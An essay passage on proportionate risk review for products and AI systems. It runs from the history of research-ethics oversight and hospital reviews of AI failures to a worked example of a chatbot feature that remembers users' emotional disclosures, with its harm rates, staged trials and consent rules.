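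**Low-risk changes should pass without a ruling.** Gary Ellis advised in a 1995 letter that researchers should not decide for themselves whether their work was exempt, so exempt studies again had to wait for a ruling. A product team should be able to answer a few questions, file the answers and launch. But a team in a hurry will answer in its own favour, as Meta's teams could. It helps to ask for facts that an auditor can check, such as whether a change affects what data the product stores, rather than for the team's opinion of the risk. Random audits would then show how often teams get the facts wrong.

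**An AI review should record outcomes and drop categories that catch nothing.** When Charles McCarthy defended the review of surveys in 1979, he had no records to show whether it was working. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for hospitals to keep better records, based on the meetings where surgeons discuss cases that went badly. Staff would reconstruct each AI failure or near miss without blaming anyone, and record what triggered it, how the risk arose, how it affected care and what should change. Each correction would have a deadline and a person responsible for it.

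One of the paper's cases involves methotrexate, which can be very dangerous if a patient takes a weekly dose every day. In this case, an AI system trusts a wrong label on a pill bottle, and the remedy is an automatic check on how often the patient takes the drug. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications in five such cases, but the cases were only illustrations and both reviewers seem to be among the paper's authors. Mui and colleagues say hospitals still need to test the method in practice.

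Dropping a category because its reviews find nothing is risky, since those reviews may be deterring people or guarding against something rare. If 300 reviews find no problem, we can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 100. That is low enough for problems with the wording of a menu, but not for help with biological weapons. Reviews should therefore keep covering catastrophic dangers even if they find nothing. For other categories, a company can replace full review with random checks, so that it notices if problems appear later.

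### A chatbot that remembers feelings

Suppose a company has a chatbot with 50 million users and wants to add a feature that remembers what they say about their feelings. One user tells the chatbot in March that she has had a miscarriage, and in June it asks how she is coping. The question may be a great comfort to her, but she shares a tablet with her mother, who didn't know about the pregnancy and sees the question first.

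The reviewers start by defining the harms. "Exposure" means that someone else learns of a disclosure through the chatbot and the user suffers seriously for it, for example by losing a job or having to leave home. User reports and surveys would show when this had happened. "Crisis" means a mental health emergency, and "dependence" means that the user sees less of other people. To show that the feature causes either, the company would need to compare users who have it with similar users who don't. One reviewer also objects that a machine's sympathy is inauthentic. Nobody can say what would show that this had harmed someone, so the reviewers leave it off the list unless she can turn it into a claim about how users fare.

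The baseline is the same chatbot without the memory, because people already leave ordinary chats open on shared tablets. Suppose such exposure seriously harms 1 in 20,000 users over three months without the memory and 3 in 20,000 with it. The memory then adds serious harm for 2 in 20,000 users, or 1 in 10,000.

The risk to any one user is small, since the feature has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming her in this way. A psychologist who tested it on 200 volunteers would expect to harm one person in every fifty such studies, and a review board might well call the risk minimal. But if all 50 million users have the feature, it will seriously harm about 5,000 of them.

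| People with the feature | Extra people harmed in three months | People spared if a safeguard halves the extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 500,000 | 50 | 25 |
| 50 million | 5,000 | 2,500 |

The rate and the total are both correct, but the rate helps a user decide whether the feature is worth the risk to her, while the total helps the company decide how much work to put into safeguards. If a passcode halves the extra risk, the psychologist would spare an average of 0.01 people by adding one, while the company would spare 2,500.

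The company can't decide whether to release the feature from the total harmed alone, because benefits also grow with the number of users. If the memory gives relief to one user in 500, it helps 100,000 people. A limit on the total would also be easy to get around, since ten companies with 5 million users each could together harm 5,000 people while each reported only 500. The company therefore sets its limit as a rate, at 1 additional person in 20,000. The first design fails, and adding the passcode brings it just within the limit. That design would still harm 2,500 people, so the reviewers also look for simple ways to reduce the harm further, such as having the chatbot wait until the user brings up the miscarriage herself, which would have kept the question off the mother's screen.

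Before the full release, the company runs a trial with a million willing users and randomly picks half of them to get the feature. In the original design, exposure would harm about 75 people in the group with the memory and 25 in the other, a difference too large to attribute to chance. An increase in crises is harder to detect because crises are more common to begin with. If 1 user in 1,000 would have a crisis anyway and the feature adds 1 in 10,000, the company would see about 550 crises in the group with the feature and 500 in the other. A trial of this size would miss such an effect about two times in three. With 5 million users in each group, the company would almost certainly detect it, but by then the feature would have caused about 500 crises. So it makes sense to start with the smaller trial, fix any problem it reveals, and expand in steps while continuing to compare the groups.

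The marketing department wants to add that the feature will reduce loneliness across the country. If the reviewers count that benefit, they must also count the harm to friends who will hear from users less often. The company drops the claim and cites only the comfort to users, so the reviewers can leave out the friends too. The company still can't ignore a husband whose depression a user describes to the chatbot, because he is a particular person whom the feature could harm, even though he has never used it.

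Even if the trial found no harm, saving these disclosures secretly would fail the test for rights. The chatbot has to ask before it first saves one, and it has to work normally for people who say no. Users can read and delete what it has saved, and the company may not use the memories for advertising. A user's husband can't refuse, so the chatbot remembers that she is worried about her marriage but leaves out his diagnosis. This makes the feature slightly worse, and some users will complain that the chatbot forgot the most important thing they told it.

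The reviewers leave out one large question, whether people who grow up with such chatbots will make fewer friends, because no trial could answer it before the release. The company assigns that question to its head of user research. She reports on it every January to the executives who decide on releases, and she can require them to reconsider the feature.

After the launch, the product team wants to change the colour of the button that deletes a memory. Under Facebook's 2014 guidelines, a test of the button might have gone to enhanced review because the memories concern emotions. This company instead asks whether a change affects what the chatbot saves, who can see it or when the chatbot mentions it. The button's colour affects none of these, so the change goes live at once. That could be a mistake if the new colour is pale grey on white and people stop finding the button, though an audit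 might reveal the problem. A new version of the underlying model gets automated tests because it might start mentioning miscarriages at bad moments, even though nobody intended it to.

A year later, the company looks at the results of its reviews. Of 60 reviews of who could see the memories, 12 led to a safer design, so the company continues these reviews. Another 300 reviews checked translations of the permission request, and none found a problem. The company stops reviewing every translation and checks one in twenty at random. If a check shows that the "no" button has been translated as "not now" in some language, the company can go back to reviewing them all.
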